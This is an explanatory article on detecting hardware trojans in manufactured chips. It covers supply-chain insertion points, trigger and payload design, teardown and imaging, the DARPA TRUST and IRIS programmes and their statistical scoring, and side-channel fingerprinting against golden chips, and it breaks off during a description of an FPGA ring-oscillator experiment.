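# Detecting hardware trojans in finished chips by imaging, teardown and electrical fingerprinting

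## What a hardware trojan is and what an inspector compares a chip with

A hardware trojan is a hidden, malicious change to a chip's circuitry. It can leak a secret key, corrupt a calculation, slow the chip down or stop it altogether. A software patch can't remove it, so it stays in place for as long as the chip is in use. The worry arises mostly because few companies that design advanced chips also make them. The others send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms, and get back finished chips whose insides are very hard to check.

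Inspectors can strip a chip and photograph it under an electron microscope, look through it with infrared light or X-rays, or measure its power use and signal timing. With each method, the inspector compares the chip with a reference, and how much they can conclude depends heavily on what that reference is.

### Inside the package

The working part of a chip is the die, a flat piece of silicon that carries the circuit. Its transistors, which act as electrical switches, lie at the surface. Manufacturers form them partly by doping, which means implanting small amounts of other elements into chosen regions of the silicon to set how those regions conduct. A modern digital chip has hundreds of thousands to billions of transistors, according to *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering.

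Designers usually build chips from standard cells instead of drawing each transistor. A standard cell is a ready-made block of a few transistors that performs one logic function. An inverter turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, an AND gate outputs 1 only when all its inputs are 1, and a flip-flop stores a single bit. The same cells recur all over the chip. Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries*, describe the usual floor plan as a ring of connection pads around a grid, with each cell occupying one or more sites on the grid. Some sites stay empty or hold filler cells, which perform no logic, and an attacker can use this spare room.

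Layers of metal wiring, separated by insulation, are stacked above the transistors. Vertical metal connections called vias join one layer to the next. A signal may travel up through several layers and back down elsewhere, so a photograph of one layer shows only part of its route. The transistors and wiring together are much thinner than the plain silicon beneath them. The package, usually plastic, protects the die and connects it to a circuit board.

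### From specification to delivery

A chip begins as a written specification, which engineers turn into code in a hardware description language. They usually license some finished blocks of code from other firms because that is cheaper than writing everything themselves. Software then converts the code into a netlist, which is a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Other software assigns each gate a position on the chip and routes the wires. This produces the layout file, a geometric drawing of every layer, usually in a format called GDSII.

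Some companies do all this in-house. Others hand the code or the netlist to an external design house (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains*, 2023). Design houses commonly also add scan chains, extra wiring that links the flip-flops so a tester can load and read the chip's internal state.

The designer then passes the layout to other companies. Mask shops convert it into photomasks, the stencils the foundry uses to print each layer onto silicon wafers. Assembly and test companies package and check the dies, and distributors ship them. In a conference talk summarised by SEMI (2026), the semiconductor industry's trade association, Daniel O'Loughlin of Qualcomm mapped this chain and concluded that no single company can see all of it.

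An attacker could insert a trojan at many of these points. An employee or the supplier of a licensed block could put a malicious function into the code, and compromised design software could add one during conversion. An intruder could alter the layout file on its way to the foundry or in the foundry's storage. Foundry staff could change the file, the masks or the doping. Some of these attacks need few people. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack in which one person with access to the files swaps some standard cells for others, and the normal production line then makes the altered chips.

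Sources disagree about the stages at which a hardware trojan can be inserted. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, limits insertion into the chip itself to design, integration of the separate blocks, and manufacturing. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), introducing its study *Analysis of Hardware Manipulations in Distributed Manufacturing Processes*, says insertion is possible at almost all stages of development and production. Much of this difference is a matter of definition, because the German study also covered circuit boards. Its experimenters hid additional chips under coils and capacitors on a laptop's mainboard, where, according to idw's *Threat from Hardware Trojans* (2024), they were barely noticeable under a microscope or even on X-ray. An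 extra chip on a board is a serious problem, but it leaves the die of the original chip untouched, so finding it is a different task.

The NIST paper also ranks attackers. It scores the threat at 10 when the designer, integrator and manufacturer all collude, 8 without the manufacturer and 6 without the designer. These scores are judgements of relative severity, not measurements, but the reasoning is sound enough. A designer knows which signals in the circuit almost never occur and can use them to hide a trojan, whereas a manufacturer has to fit extra hardware into someone else's design. A foundry employee who wants a precisely targeted trojan must first work out what the design does.

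### Trigger and payload

Most trojans have a trigger, which detects a particular condition, and a payload, which then does the damage. A trojan is also intentional by definition. Sisejkovic and colleagues note that without intent it would be equivalent to a random fault.

An attacker could add a small circuit to a processor that moves data over 64 parallel wires. The circuit outputs 1 only when those wires carry one secret 64-bit value, and its output is connected to a signal that halts the processor. The comparison circuit is the trigger, and the connection that forces the halt is the payload. Until someone sends the secret value, the chip computes what its designers intended. Sisejkovic and colleagues describe a more elaborate trojan in a processor's instruction decoder, which stops all execution when it detects a specific sequence of instructions. They imagine it in the control unit of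 a radar.

Jain, Zhou and Guin, in *Survey of Recent Developments for Hardware Trojan Detection*, start with the simplest trigger, an AND gate with *p* inputs taken from the chip's inputs or internal wires. A sequential trigger adds memory, such as a counter that releases the payload only after the trigger condition has occurred many times. An analog trigger can work without counting logic. In a design known as A2, a capacitor gains a little charge each time a nearby wire switches and slowly leaks it, so it sets off the payload only if the wire switches often enough in a short time. Some trojans have no trigger and are active from the moment the chip powers up.

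Manufacturers test every chip, but these tests are designed to find defects. Test engineers use the netlist to generate input patterns that would expose faults such as a wire stuck permanently at 0. The trojan's gates are not in the netlist, so no pattern targets them. Where the foundry also runs the tests, as Jain and colleagues observe, an attacker there can read the patterns in advance and pick a trigger that none of them sets off.

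Trying every input instead is hopeless once the trigger is wide enough. A trigger on *p* wires that responds to one value has 2^*p* possibilities. For 64 wires:

2^64 = 18,446,744,073,709,551,616, or about 1.8 × 10^19.

A tester that applied a billion different values every second would need about 585 years to go through them all, and on average half that to hit the right one. An hour of random testing at the same speed covers 3.6 × 10^12 values, which gives a chance of about one in five million of setting the trojan off. If the trigger needs two particular 64-bit values in succession, the number of possibilities rises to 2^128. A 20-bit trigger, by contrast, has only about a million settings, and the same tester would exhaust them in roughly a thousandth of a second. (All this assumes that the tester can set the 64 wires freely. With wires deep inside the circuit it often cannot, and then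 the odds are worse.)

But a wide trigger needs more gates, which take up space and draw power. Recognising a 64-bit value takes 63 two-input AND gates, plus an inverter for every position where the secret value has a 0. The attacker therefore trades a small trigger against one that is hard to set off. Trippel and colleagues describe the two classic electrical approaches to detection as targeting opposite sides of this trade-off. Measuring power or timing works best against large triggers, and functional testing works against small ones, because a trigger with few conditions is easy to set off by accident. A2 is hard for both to detect because it is small and also hard to set off.

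### What an alteration looks like in silicon

Researchers have classified trojans by trigger, effect, location and the stage at which someone inserts them. A person inspecting a finished chip needs to know what physical trace there is to find.

Added cells leave the plainest trace. The die has transistors where the drawing shows filler or nothing, along with new wires to connect them. The customer would notice a larger chip, so the attacker must find or create gaps in the existing layout. Trippel and colleagues analysed more than 60 layouts of three circuits, many with published defences against insertion, and found that even the effective defences left tens to thousands of ways to fit in a given trojan. Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues then tested defences in a contest, described in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*. It used a 7 nm technology node, where the number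 labels a generation of manufacturing process and is no longer a measured size. Four teams with a total of 23 designers hardened the layouts, and three attackers tried to insert trojans. Even the highly optimised layouts kept some exploitable weakness, although the rules barred the attackers from removing filler cells, which would have made insertion easier.

Replaced cells are harder to spot because the attacker exchanges one standard cell for another of the same width, which leaves the number of cells unchanged. An inspector can see the swap only if the two cells look different in the image. In 2019 Trippel and colleagues knew of no trojan of this kind that was both stealthy and controllable, and set the whole class aside. Dorschel and colleagues have since designed a working backdoor for a small processor by replacing cells with others that look alike.

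An attacker may change a chip's wiring without moving any transistors, for example by cutting a wire, moving a via, or rerouting a signal to a neighbouring gate. Removing a connection can be enough to disable a safeguard. Even a sharp image of the transistor layer will not show these changes, so the inspector has to image the metal layers as well.

Changed doping alters how a transistor conducts while its outline stays the same, which makes it close to invisible in ordinary images.

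The last kind of trojan is a malicious function already present in the finished design. Because it is in the code, it is also in the netlist, the layout file and every chip, so the silicon matches the layout. This is the main concern when a rival designed the chip, and no check of the foundry's work would reveal it.

### Three things to compare with

The best reference for imaging is a trusted layout file, the designer's own copy from before the file went out to anyone else. An inspector photographs the die and checks cell by cell, or wire by wire, whether the silicon matches the layout. A match is evidence that the foundry built what the file describes, down to whatever detail the images resolve, but not that the file itself is free of trojans. Dorschel and colleagues explicitly assume that the finished design is benign, and they leave untrusted employees, subverted design software and malicious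 licensed blocks out of scope. Design companies also guard their layout files closely, and a customer who buys a chip on the market does not have one.

Electrical methods more often rely on a golden chip, a chip known or assumed to be free of trojans. The inspector records its power use, electromagnetic emission or signal delays and looks for chips that deviate. Even trojan-free chips differ physically from one another, and this process variation can hide the effect of a small trojan. A match is reassuring only to the extent that the golden chip can be trusted. Knechtel and colleagues object that someone who distrusts the foundry has no good reason to trust any particular chip from it. If the trojan is in the masks, every chip in the batch has it, so comparing them with one another won't reveal it. The inspector can instead measure a few chips and then take them apart to check that they were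 clean, or replace the golden chip with a simulation, which again requires a trusted design.

The remaining option is to look for signs within the chip itself, without a reference. Jain and colleagues describe a method by Stern and others that uses scan chains. An infrared laser shone through the back of the die maps the places that switch at a chosen frequency. When the chip runs normally, the map shows all the flip-flops. When an alternating pattern of 1s and 0s moves through the scan chain, the map shows only the flip-flops in the chain. A flip-flop that appears only in the first map is suspicious, because an attacker would have kept the trojan's memory out of the test circuitry. The inspector doesn't need to know what the chip does. But the method finds only trojans that have their own flip-flops, and a suspicious flip-flop still needs an explanation because some honest designs leave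 a few out of the chain.

### Destroying the sample or sparing it

Recovering a full netlist from a chip generally destroys the chip. Karadağ and colleagues describe how analysts typically dissolve a plastic package with acid, then remove the die's layers one at a time by etching, polishing or ion beam. They photograph each layer in thousands of small overlapping tiles, and software stitches the tiles together and aligns the layers. The results can be very detailed, and Jain and colleagues rate confidence in them as high. They rate non-destructive methods as less reliable, but these methods leave the chip working. Infrared and X-ray imaging could in principle check every chip before it goes into service. However, Dorschel and colleagues note that such methods have so far either needed a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays, or offered limited resolution.

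Teardown destroys the chip, so analysts also have to infer the condition of the chips that will be used. They assume that all the chips came from the same masks and the same process, which is often reasonable. A trojan in a shared mask will appear in every die printed with that mask, so one good teardown reveals a great deal about the rest. But an adversary who expects inspection has strong reason to break this assumption by making a second version of the altered layers and mixing a few bad chips into an otherwise clean delivery.

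If a fraction *f* of a large delivery carries the trojan and inspectors destroy *n* chips chosen at random, the probability that none of those chips is altered is (1 − *f*)^*n*. With one chip in a hundred altered, ten teardowns miss the trojan about 90 per cent of the time. A 95 per cent chance of catching at least one altered chip takes 299 teardowns, assuming the analysts recognise the trojan in every altered chip they examine.

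### Has anyone found one?

Apparently, no one has publicly confirmed a trojan inserted during a chip's manufacture. Sisejkovic and colleagues, writing for Germany's federal cybersecurity innovation agency, knew of no confirmed real-world case, and *A Survey of Chip-Based Hardware Backdoors* (2024), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, remarks on a "striking lack" of them. Some people blamed a trojan when a Syrian radar system failed to warn of an air strike, but that remained speculation. In October 2026, Antipov's *В кошельках Trezor также обнаружены шпионские чипы* reported that spy chips had been found in Trezor wallets, which store the keys to cryptocurrency. A spy chip in a product is hardware tampering, but it does not show that anyone altered a genuine chip's circuitry during manufacture.

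The lack of public cases is hard to interpret. Attackers may find software cheaper and less risky, or well-made trojans may go undetected. Companies that find one may also keep quiet to protect their business. With no captured specimens to practise on, researchers have had to build their own trojans, so every published detection rate measures how well they found trojans that colleagues on the project or at a cooperating laboratory had planted.

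## The DARPA TRUST programme: measuring how well trojans are detected

In January 2008 DARPA, the US military's research agency, sent three contractors four identical copies of a chip with malicious circuits hidden in it. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Hunt for the Kill Switch* (2008), the contractors had until the end of May to find as many of these circuits as they could. This was a qualifying round for TRUST in Integrated Circuits, a three-year programme to develop ways to check chips and, more unusually, to measure how well those checks worked.

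### Why DARPA started it

The Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, had examined the military's chip supply as manufacturing moved abroad. The military bought only 1 or 2 per cent of the world's chips, so it had little influence over where the industry built its factories. The board's report, *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005), warned that neither electrical testing nor reverse engineering could reliably detect a compromised chip. In a slide in the appendix, Randy Goodall of SEMATECH, an industry research consortium, was equally pessimistic about non-destructive imaging. An instrument would have to resolve nanometre-sized structures through the package and the upper layers, and Goodall wondered how its cost would compare with the cost of building a small factory.

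The board mostly wanted the military to secure trustworthy suppliers. The Pentagon had already begun a Trusted Foundry programme, at first with IBM, but this could meet only part of its needs. In Defense One's *Building trust into integrated circuits* (2008), Brian Cohen of the Institute for Defense Analyses says that large foreign manufacturers could not readily get security clearance for their plants and staff. The military would therefore keep buying chips from factories it couldn't vouch for. The board also recommended an annual competition to try out defences against tampering, and IEEE Spectrum traces TRUST to the board's alarm that no adequate test existed.

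DARPA invited proposals in early 2007 and awarded the first contracts that October. Dean Collins, deputy director of the DARPA office in charge, was more optimistic about reverse engineering than the board had been. He told Defense One that some companies could already take a chip apart and report exactly what was in it, but that this could take six months. He wanted the same answer much sooner. He also wanted to give purchasing officials a number for how far they could trust a chip, to weigh against its cost and availability.

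### The three tasks and the teams

Collins (2008), in *Trust in Integrated Circuits*, divided the work into three tasks. The design task was to determine whether licensed blocks or design software had added anything to an application-specific chip between specification and layout. Collins thought this was perhaps the hardest task. Commercial design tools check that a circuit does everything in the specification, but generally not that it does nothing else.

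The foundry task was to check whether the finished chip matched a trusted layout. The last task concerned field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic the customer sets after manufacture by loading a configuration file. FPGAs were then the dominant chips in modern weapons, and nobody could verify the loaded file without relying on the vendor's tools.

Of these, the foundry task is closest to inspecting finished chips. Collins expected to combine teardown with non-destructive measurement. The engineers could delayer only one chip, which would have nine or more layers and features at the 90 nm node or below. They would then need an enormous amount of computing to compare their images with the layout. The techniques being tested included cutting into the die with an ion beam while an electron microscope photographed the exposed surface, and X-ray tomography, which builds a three-dimensional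 picture without cutting.

DARPA assigned the attack, the manufacture of the test chips and the scoring to different teams. MIT Lincoln Laboratory led the red team, which devised the malicious insertions. The Information Sciences Institute (ISI) at the University of Southern California produced the test chips, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) worked out how to score the results. Raytheon led the main detection team, which included BAE Systems and the design-software company Cadence, while Luna Innovations worked on FPGAs. Xradia, a maker of X-ray microscopes, handled X-ray analysis with Stanford, Argonne National Laboratory and ISI, which therefore helped to develop a way of inspecting chips as well as making them.

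The teams had to assume a strong opponent, which Collins (2007) describes in *DARPA "TRUST in IC's" Effort* as a state with a modern semiconductor industry and the staff and patience to do serious harm. The APL team assumed that such an opponent could access the design. In *Metrics for TRUST in Integrated Circuits* (Wilt, Meitzler and DeVale, 2008), they point out that a supplier's clean record proves little, because the opponent may leave many designs alone and alter only one that is worth the risk of exposure. Every design that passes through untrusted hands therefore needs its own check.

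### Counting changes instead of trojans

On the programme's web page, *TRUST*, DARPA explains its main decision, which was to treat any change to the chip as the signal. The traditional approach looks for the trojan itself. An inspector therefore only has to notice that the silicon differs from the trusted version, not work out what extra gates do or whether anyone meant harm. This suits teardown, because software can compare images with a layout without understanding the circuit.

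The drawback is that foundries also make legitimate changes. To improve polishing, they add patches of unused metal, called fill, and make other small changes to the wiring, called cheese. Wilt and colleagues required the comparison to ignore these and pick out the unexpected differences. An attacker could presumably try to disguise an alteration as fill or cheese. Counting changes also can't reveal a malicious function that was already in the trusted layout.

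DARPA also scored the results for each element, meaning a single transistor or wire. The detection rate is the share of altered elements that the inspector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unaltered elements that the inspector flags.

Collins illustrated this in 2007 with a chip of a million transistors, two of them rogue. One inspector tests transistor by transistor and flags one of the rogue pair along with four sound transistors:

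detection rate = 1/2 = 50%

false-alarm rate = 4/1,000,000 = 0.0004%

Another inspector reports only that an adder, a block of 2,048 transistors containing both rogues, doesn't work properly. This counts as flagging all 2,048:

detection rate = 2/2 = 100%

false-alarm rate = (2,048 − 2)/1,000,000 = about 0.2%

The scoring favours methods that can identify the exact transistor. The report about the adder has a false-alarm rate about 500 times higher, and twice the limit DARPA later set. A buyer worried about sabotage might well prefer that report anyway, because it catches the whole trojan and gives its rough location.

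### The Phase I targets

Wilt and colleagues list the first-year targets a team had to meet for its task to continue. For the foundry task, it had to detect 90 per cent of altered transistors and wrongly flag no more than one unaltered transistor in a thousand. The test chip had 100,000 transistors, and the team had a total of 480 hours of human and machine time. The FPGA task had the same targets, as did the design task, except that its detection target was 80 per cent.

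These targets were modest. At about the same time, Collins was telling reporters that modern chips had a billion transistors or more, 10,000 times as many as the test chip. The false-alarm limit was also loose, since a method that only just met it would flag about 100 sound transistors on every clean chip, and someone would have to check each one before clearing the chip. Checking 100 transistors is tolerable, but at the same rate a billion-transistor chip would produce a million false alarms.

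### How much testing the targets take

A method can do well on one test chip by luck. Wilt and colleagues therefore calculated how good a result had to be for the judges to be 90 per cent confident that the method's true rates met the targets.

For false alarms, suppose the true rate is exactly one in a thousand. The method then has a 0.999 chance of correctly passing any given sound transistor. If mistakes are independent, its chance of passing *N* of them in a row is 0.999^*N*, and

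0.999^2302 ≈ 0.0999

A method with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would get through 2,302 sound transistors without a false alarm slightly less than one time in ten, and a worse method would do so even less often. If a team raises no false alarms on that many, the judges can say with 90 per cent confidence that its true rate is below one in a thousand. A test chip needs at least 2,302 transistors to show this, and a chip of that size can show it only if the team makes no mistakes.

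On the full 100,000 transistors, a team may raise up to 87 false alarms. A method with a true rate of one in a thousand would raise 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 10 between tests, and would raise 87 or fewer only about one time in ten. The limit is below 100 because the judges need a margin for this chance variation.

For detection, the altered transistors are the trials. A method that detects 90 per cent of them has a 0.9^*M* chance of finding all *M*:

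0.9^21 ≈ 0.109

0.9^22 ≈ 0.098

By this simple calculation, the red team has to alter 22 transistors and the inspectors have to find all of them. Wilt and colleagues get 21 because their formula, which uses the beta distribution, in effect treats every possible detection rate as equally likely before the test. If the red team alters more transistors, the inspectors can miss some. For example, finding 913 of 1,000 is enough.

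The formula assumes that each transistor is a separate trial, which is doubtful for added logic. A typical AND gate has six adjacent transistors, and an inspector who spots an added gate finds all six at once. Twenty-four altered transistors in four such gates are therefore closer to four trials than to 24. A method that detects 90 per cent of added gates would find all four about two times in three, and many somewhat worse methods could also find them all. A perfect score on one small trojan is therefore weaker evidence than the formula implies.

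### Methods that give one verdict per die

Some methods can't point to a single transistor. They can only report that something is wrong within a block of *r* transistors, so a chip with *N* transistors provides *N*/*r* trials. A team that raises no false alarms still needs about 2,302 trials to prove its rate, and

100,000 / 2,302 ≈ 43

On the 100,000-transistor test chip, then, the blocks could contain no more than about 43 transistors each.

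A method that compares the whole chip's power use with a reference gives one verdict, and so one trial, per die. By the same arithmetic, the team would have to test 2,302 trojan-free dies and pass them all to prove a false-alarm rate below one in a thousand. The qualifying round supplied four test chips, and Wilt and colleagues conclude that such a method would need many.

The rule is rather hard on whole-chip methods and doesn't show that they are bad at finding trojans. One false alarm per thousand dies is a far better performance than one per thousand transistors. An inspector who wrongly flags one transistor in a thousand would flag something on practically every clean die of 100,000 transistors, while a whole-chip method with the same nominal rate would pass 999 clean dies out of 1,000. Collins had listed the conversion between transistor scores and a verdict on the whole chip among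 the programme's main technical challenges.

Combining methods raises a similar difficulty. Two methods that each detect 90 per cent of altered transistors will together detect 99 per cent if their misses are unrelated, but still only 90 per cent if they miss the same transistors. Wilt and colleagues warn that assuming independence could make a combination look better than it is, and they propose correcting for this with a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the results depend on one another.

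### Later phases and contracts

DARPA planned three one-year phases. In each new phase, the teams would have to examine more transistors in less time, with a higher detection rate and fewer false alarms.

Defense Industry Daily's *Secure Semiconductors* lists the main contracts. Raytheon received $11.9 million for Phase I in October 2007, $10.7 million for Phase II in December 2008 and another $10.7 million for Phase III in February 2010. The University of Southern California had a $13 million contract for the test chips. These contracts total $46.3 million, but the programme presumably cost more, since the list has no separate entries for Luna or Xradia. Testing detection methods fairly is itself expensive, since the test chips cost more than any single phase of Raytheon's work.

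Contractors had to meet targets in each phase to continue to the next, so Raytheon's Phase II and III contracts suggest that DARPA was satisfied with its progress. The contracts don't show how many of the planted alterations Raytheon found or how many false alarms it raised.

### IRIS: working without the design

TRUST relied on a trusted version of the design at some stage. The military also bought many chips that foreign companies had designed, and it had no layouts to compare these with. In 2010 DARPA started a successor programme, Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits (IRIS), to work out what a chip does from the chip itself. DARPA's programme page, *IRIS*, describes doing this non-destructively and from limited specifications. Imaging would identify the devices on the die, and software would then determine how they connect. DARPA classed the connection problem as NP-complete,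 meaning no known method solves every large case in a practical amount of time. IRIS also aimed to estimate a chip's useful life from a small number of samples.

This was a much more ambitious task. An inspector with a trusted layout can flag a difference without understanding it. Without one, the inspector has to work out what the chip does and then decide which functions don't belong. A limited specification may not be enough to decide this, because an undocumented test mode and a backdoor can both look like functions missing from the specification.

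DARPA's February 2011 budget request listed $10 million for IRIS in 2010, $22.9 million in 2011 and $30 million in 2012. DARPA wanted tools that would work on chips at the 32 nm node, then the leading edge. In 2012, the teams were first to derive the functions of unaltered chips at the older 45 nm node. ISI again supplied the test material, and USC Viterbi's *Good Chip, Bad Chip, Evil Chip* (2011) reports that it was to deliver about ten designs over three years. The programme lasted longer than that, and Arizona Board of Regents' *Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits (IRIS) Phase III* records a small research grant that ran until May 2018.

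Some of the equipment reached military laboratories. In September 2014 DARPA announced that SRI International, a research institute, had delivered a scanning infrared laser microscope to the Navy's laboratory in Crane, Indiana, for forensic work on suspect chips. That December DARPA reported that researchers from the Navy, the Air Force and ISI had traced a chip's erratic behaviour to a design fault and corrected it with a laser, leaving the chip usable. The erratic behaviour gave the researchers something to trace, whereas a well-made trojan causes no malfunction until it is triggered.

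### No published scores

DARPA has made public the goals, the scoring rules and many of the contract sums, but apparently no detection or false-alarm rates for either programme. Draper and French (2015) summarise the purpose of the IRIS test chips in *IRIS (Integrity and Reliability in Integrated Circuits) Test Article Generation (ITAG)*, but don't report how the inspectors did on them. In its list of past projects, the USC Information Sciences Institute mentions a "black hat" team that built benchmark trojans for DARPA and analysed the defenders' capabilities, but it gives no results.

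The secrecy may well be deliberate. In 2005 the Defense Science Board urged the Pentagon to keep its detection capabilities closely protected, arguing that an adversary who knew what inspectors could see would tailor an attack to avoid detection.

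## Side-channel fingerprinting against golden chips

DARPA's contractors didn't publish their scores, but other researchers have published extensively on electrical methods. Much of this work follows *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues, 2007), which proposed tearing down only a few chips and judging the rest by their side channels, the physical by-products of a chip's work, such as power use, heat, electromagnetic emission and signal delay. A trojan may leave every output correct during testing, but its gates usually draw some power, and they slightly slow the wires they connect to.

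### The 2007 method

UNM's *HOST Hardware Trojans III* (2017), a set of lecture slides from the University of New Mexico, outlines the procedure:

1. Pick a few chips, run a fixed set of inputs on each and record its power use over time. The inputs should exercise as much of the circuit as possible.
2. Tear these chips down and check them against the layout. If they are clean, their recordings become the reference.
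3. Calculate the average recording and the ways in which the clean chips differ from it. Together these form the fingerprint.
4. Run the same inputs on every other chip and test whether its recording fits the fingerprint.

The slides give a chip's power use as

*P* = (½*CV*² + *QV*)*fN* + *IV*

where *V* is the supply voltage, *C* the electrical capacitance that the gates charge and discharge, *Q* the charge that passes straight through a gate as it switches, *f* the clock frequency, *N* the amount of switching and *I* the leakage current. A trojan's gates add to the leakage whenever they have power, and they add to the rest only when they switch. Slowing the clock reduces the switching power but not the leakage, so an inspector can separate the two by measuring at different speeds.

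A suspect chip's recording is the sum of the average clean recording, the chip's own process variation, measurement noise and any signal a trojan adds. Only the measurement noise changes from one run to the next.

Suppose that clean chips draw 100 milliwatts (mW) on average, with a standard deviation of 2 mW between chips. A trojan adds 0.1 mW, and a single reading has random noise of 5 mW. One reading is useless, but the noise in an average of *n* readings is 5/√*n*:

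10,000 readings: 5/100 = 0.05 mW

1,000,000 readings: 5/1,000 = 0.005 mW

With repeated readings, the inspector can measure this chip's power use very precisely, but they don't reduce the 2 mW of process variation, so the inspector still doesn't know how much power the chip would have used without the trojan. If the inspector flags every chip above 104 mW, about 23 in 1,000 clean chips and about 26 in 1,000 altered ones will fail.

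Agrawal and colleagues used the fact that clean chips differ from one another in regular ways. For example, a die whose transistors switch on a little too easily draws more current throughout the recording, so all the points rise together. The inspector can find such patterns with the Karhunen–Loève expansion. The inspector first uses the clean recordings to calculate a covariance matrix, a table of how the power at each moment varies with the power at every other moment. The matrix's eigenvectors are independent patterns of variation, and its eigenvalues measure how much of the variation each accounts for. A few patterns usually account for most of it. The inspector subtracts the clean average and these few patterns from the suspect chip's recording, then examines what is left.

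In the example, suppose the subtraction reduces the variation between clean chips from 2 mW to 0.02 mW and leaves half of the trojan's 0.1 mW. The trojan then puts its chip 2.5 standard deviations from normal instead of 0.05. But if the trojan's power use rises and falls exactly as the rest of the chip's does, the subtraction removes the trojan's signal too. The number of teardowns also matters, because *K* clean chips can reveal at most *K* − 1 patterns. With ten reference chips, an inspector can learn at most nine patterns, and a clean chip that varies in some other way may look suspicious.

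### What the simulations found

Agrawal and colleagues tried this on simulated circuits for two common encryption methods, AES and RSA. Their trojans used counters or comparators as triggers and ranged from 10 per cent of the circuit's size down to 0.01 per cent. To model process variation, they randomly changed the properties of the standard cells by up to 2, 5 or 7.5 per cent. They detected trojans about 0.1 to 0.01 per cent of the main circuit's size.

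This was an impressive start, but it used no real chips. Lecomte, Fournier and Maurine (2017), in *An On-Chip Technique to Detect Hardware Trojans and Assist Counterfeit Identification*, object that the simulations left out measurement noise. Jin and Makris, in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint*, warn that the method works best when the trojan is fairly large and process variation is fairly low, and that it may miss small trojans when variation is 7.5 per cent.

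Agrawal and colleagues wrote that finding even smaller trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require companies to change how they design chips. The smallest trojan in the simulations was 0.01 per cent of the chip's size, equivalent to 10,000 transistors in a chip of 100 million. The 64-bit trigger described earlier takes only about 440 transistors, counting its AND gates and inverters, which is less than a twentieth of that size.

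### Signal delay

Measuring timing is one way around the problem of size. A signal passes through only a small number of gates on its way across a chip, so a trojan that is negligible relative to the whole chip may still significantly affect the delay of a single path. UNM's *HOST Hardware Trojans II* (2018) describes how a trigger adds delay by putting electrical load on the wires it reads, and how a payload can add delay by inserting a gate into the path it alters.

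Jin and Makris simulated a circuit for DES, an older encryption standard, with an area equal to 3,147 simple gates. Three of their trojans were comparators that could change a signal, each the size of four gates, or 0.13 per cent of the circuit. The fourth was a 24-gate counter that only read a signal. They applied 163 input patterns and timed all 64 outputs, which gave 10,432 delays per chip. For each output, they used principal component analysis to reduce the 163 delays to three numbers, so that each chip became a point in three-dimensional space. They then drew the smallest convex shape that enclosed all the clean chips for each output, and treated a chip as suspect if it fell well outside any of the 64 shapes.

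With 7.5 per cent process variation, the method caught all the chips with comparators. The counter was harder to detect despite being six times larger, because reading a signal delays it less than passing it through an extra gate. Jin and Makris concluded that the method needed more work for trojans like the counter.

The perfect score for the comparators relied on shapes drawn around 990 simulated clean chips. The procedure requires a teardown of every reference chip, and few buyers could afford 990 teardowns. The shapes also enclose all 990 chips by construction, so these chips can't be used to estimate how often the method would flag a new clean chip.

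Exurville, Fournier and colleagues timed each bit of an AES circuit on an FPGA by disturbing its clock, and examined how much the delays varied between dies (*Practical measurements of data path delays for IP authentication & integrity verification*). UNM also describes a 2016 method by Ismari and colleagues that replaces the golden chip with a single simulation. Ismari's group timed paths to within about 25 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) with a circuit built into the chip, then averaged each path's delay over many chips. Averaging pushes random variation towards zero but preserves any delay that a trojan adds to every chip.

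### Comparing parts of the same chip

Process variation affects neighbouring parts of a die in much the same way, so one part can serve as a reference for another. Du, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Self-Referencing*, choose inputs that make one region of the chip busy while the others stay mostly idle. They measure the current for each region and calculate, for every pair of regions *i* and *j*,

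*S* = (*Iᵢ* − *Iⱼ*)/*Iᵢ*

Suppose an adder normally draws 50 milliamps (mA) and a subtractor 40 mA, so that *S* = 0.2. On a die that draws 2 per cent more current everywhere, the figures are 51 and 40.8 mA, and *S* is still 0.2. If a trojan in the subtractor adds 0.1 mA, *S* falls to about 0.198. Random differences between individual transistors also largely cancel when enough gates switch together, and Du and colleagues found that 50 were enough. Gradual differences across the die don't cancel, so a clean subtractor that drew 0.25 per cent more current relative to the adder would produce the same *S* as the trojan.

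Du and colleagues simulated 500 clean and 500 altered versions of a 32-bit arithmetic unit, with a trojan occupying less than 0.01 per cent of the unit's area. Their method flagged 94.1 per cent of the altered chips and 0.9 per cent of the clean ones. In a delivery of 10,000 chips with 100 altered, these rates would give about 94 correct detections, six misses and 89 false alarms. The test would help select those 183 flagged chips for closer examination, but a flag alone would not establish that a chip had been altered.

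They also tried it on ten FPGAs running a small processor. They put a trojan occupying 0.08 per cent of the area into two of them, and identified both boards and the region containing the trojan. But they set the limits using the eight clean boards, and the two clean boards in the final test were among those eight. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about false alarms, and the method still needed golden chips to set its limits.

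In 2010, Aarestad and colleagues tested a larger sample of purpose-made silicon. According to UNM, they used 45 chips from IBM's 65 nm process, each with 4,000 sites where they could switch on a small extra current to imitate a trojan. They tried nine sites and ten current levels, from 8 to 62 microamps, which gave 4,050 altered measurements to compare with 45 clean ones. They measured the current at four supply points on each chip and plotted the readings against one another in pairs. Clean chips lay close to a line, and the researchers counted a chip as altered if it was more than three standard deviations from the line in any plot. They detected more of the imitation trojans after using calibration circuits on each chip to correct for differences in its wiring and connections.

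### Twenty-four FPGA boards

Lecomte and colleagues compared whole production lots instead of single chips, assuming an attacker would alter every chip in a lot. They spread 60 ring oscillators across an FPGA. A ring oscillator is a loop of gates whose output keeps flipping, and it slows down when the local supply voltage drops. They added a shift register of up to 64 bits as a stand-in for a trojan.

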